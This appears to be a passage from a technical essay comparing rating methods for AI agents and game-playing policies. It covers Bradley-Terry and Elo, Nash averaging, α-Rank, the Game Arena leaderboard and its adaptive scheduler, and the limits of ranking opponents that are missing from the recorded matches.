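Elo did well on both kinds of data. Nash averaging did badly because its adversary, the task player, chose tasks whose rankings were far from the overall one. This is strong evidence against using Nash averaging to recover a consensus ranking of agents across tasks, but little evidence about its use on matches between agents, where there is no task player. The Atari comparison also gives voting methods an advantage. The true ranking is unknown, so the researchers used the one that disagreed least with the individual games, which is itself the result of a voting method.

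### Game Arena

The November 2026 Game Arena leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which is the Elo formula fitted to all the results at once. Each model *i* has a strength γ_i, and

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

Plomecka and colleagues reduce every match to a win, draw or loss, give each of the ten games the same total weight and convert the strengths to the Elo scale. The top four were Gemini 4 Carbon at 424, Gemini 4 Argon at 361, Claude Fable 5.2 at 356 and GPT-6 Astra at 313. The 63-point gap between first and second corresponds to winning about 59% of matches. Lower in the ranking, neighbouring models were often too close to separate.

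The scheduler also uses the model to choose which matches to play. After each batch of results, it estimates its confidence in the order of each pair. Above 95% confidence, it starts reducing the number of planned matches, keeping 78% of them at 98% confidence and 48% at 99%. The leaderboard needed 147,015 matches instead of 384,200 and cost about $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million. The scheduler counted each match in the two team games four times, which exaggerated the savings there, but the reduction in the other eight games was almost the same, at 62%.

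The researchers checked the effect on accuracy by replaying an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played a complete round robin. The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 matches. It put 1.1% of model pairs in a different order from the full tournament and always found the same top five. Spreading the same number of matches evenly put 2.1% of pairs in a different order and found the same top five only 55% of the time.

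Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength for each model and that the ratings depend on the pool, the games and the matches played. Models with similar ratings can have different strengths. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated 247 and 243, but Opus won their matchups in every board game except chess, while Sol won in poker and bargaining. The researchers also publish separate rankings for each game and a profile of each model's skills.

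### When the simpler rule is good enough

The five-policy pool used earlier shows how much the choice of rule can matter. D beats B in 90% of games but loses narrowly to A and C, and E loses to every other policy. Deviation ratings match the Nash averages here because the equilibrium is unique.

| Policy | Bradley-Terry rating | Nash average | α-Rank score, large α | Rivals beaten (Copeland) | Level in repeated maximal lotteries |
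|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 230 | 0 | 30% | 3 | First, 44% |
| D | 222 | −0.09 | 10% | 2 | Second |
| C | 185 | 0 | 40% | 3 | First, 44% |
| B | 134 | 0 | 20% | 2 | First, 11% |
| E | 0 | −0.50 | 0% | 0 | Third |

D is a close second by Bradley-Terry and fourth by every other rule that doesn't tie it with B. For someone who will meet all five policies equally often, D is a better choice than C because it wins more games. But much of D's average win rate comes from heavy wins over B, so the average is unreliable when an opponent can choose a policy in response.

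Real data may show much smaller differences. Game Arena's rankings changed little under six other ways of combining the games, each of which kept at least four of the top five models. Before Liu and colleagues added redundant prompts, their equilibrium ranking of 17 models differed from the Elo ranking only in moving a few models by one or two places. In such cases, the simpler method gives nearly the same order from far fewer matches, separates the leading models and predicts how often one will beat another.

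The advantage shrinks when the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, which can happen even without a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time. If the model fit exactly, adding copies would not change Elo's predictions, so the need for protection against clones depends on how far the results depart from the model.

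Game Arena's schedule makes such departures harder to see. The confidence estimate for a pair depends partly on the two models' results against other models, so Game Arena may stop testing a pair because the formula predicts a clear winner. Pairs at least 500 points apart used only 15.5% of their planned matches, or about six in most games. That may be too few to measure an unexpected result accurately, though it is enough to confirm an expected one. An equilibrium computed from these matches would therefore rest on the least data for the pairings where a weak specialist might beat a strong model.

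Bradley-Terry is therefore a sensible default for a public ranking of general strength, provided the evaluator checks its predictions against the head-to-head results. Equilibrium methods are more useful when that check reveals large cycles, when opponents can choose their policies, or when participants can add many copies of a policy to the pool.

### Opponents outside the data

Every rule in this section uses only the recorded matches, so none can account for an opponent that never played. In a pool of KataGo and a human amateur, they all rank KataGo first. Suppose the adversary that wins 95.7% of its games against KataGo joins the pool and always loses to the amateur. α-Rank then gives each of the three a score of 1/3, Copeland gives each one win, and their Bradley-Terry ratings are within about 20 points of each other. The Nash equilibrium also gave them nearly equal probabilities.

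The choice of rule can still affect whether a search finds the missing opponent. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which policy X narrowly beats A, B, C and D, while those four beat one another in cycles, some by huge margins. A search that starts with C and repeatedly adds the best response to the α-Rank mixture finds D, A and B. Against the mixture of all four, C earns the most because its huge win over B outweighs its losses. C is already in the pool, so the search stops without finding X.

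The same search with a Nash equilibrium would find X, because X earns slightly more than 0 against the equilibrium and no policy in the pool earns more than 0. Muller and colleagues fix the α-Rank version by looking for the policy that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of margin. X beats every policy in the mixture, so it joins the pool. Both searches assume that the evaluator can examine every policy in the game. This is impossible in Go, where a training run would have to discover X.
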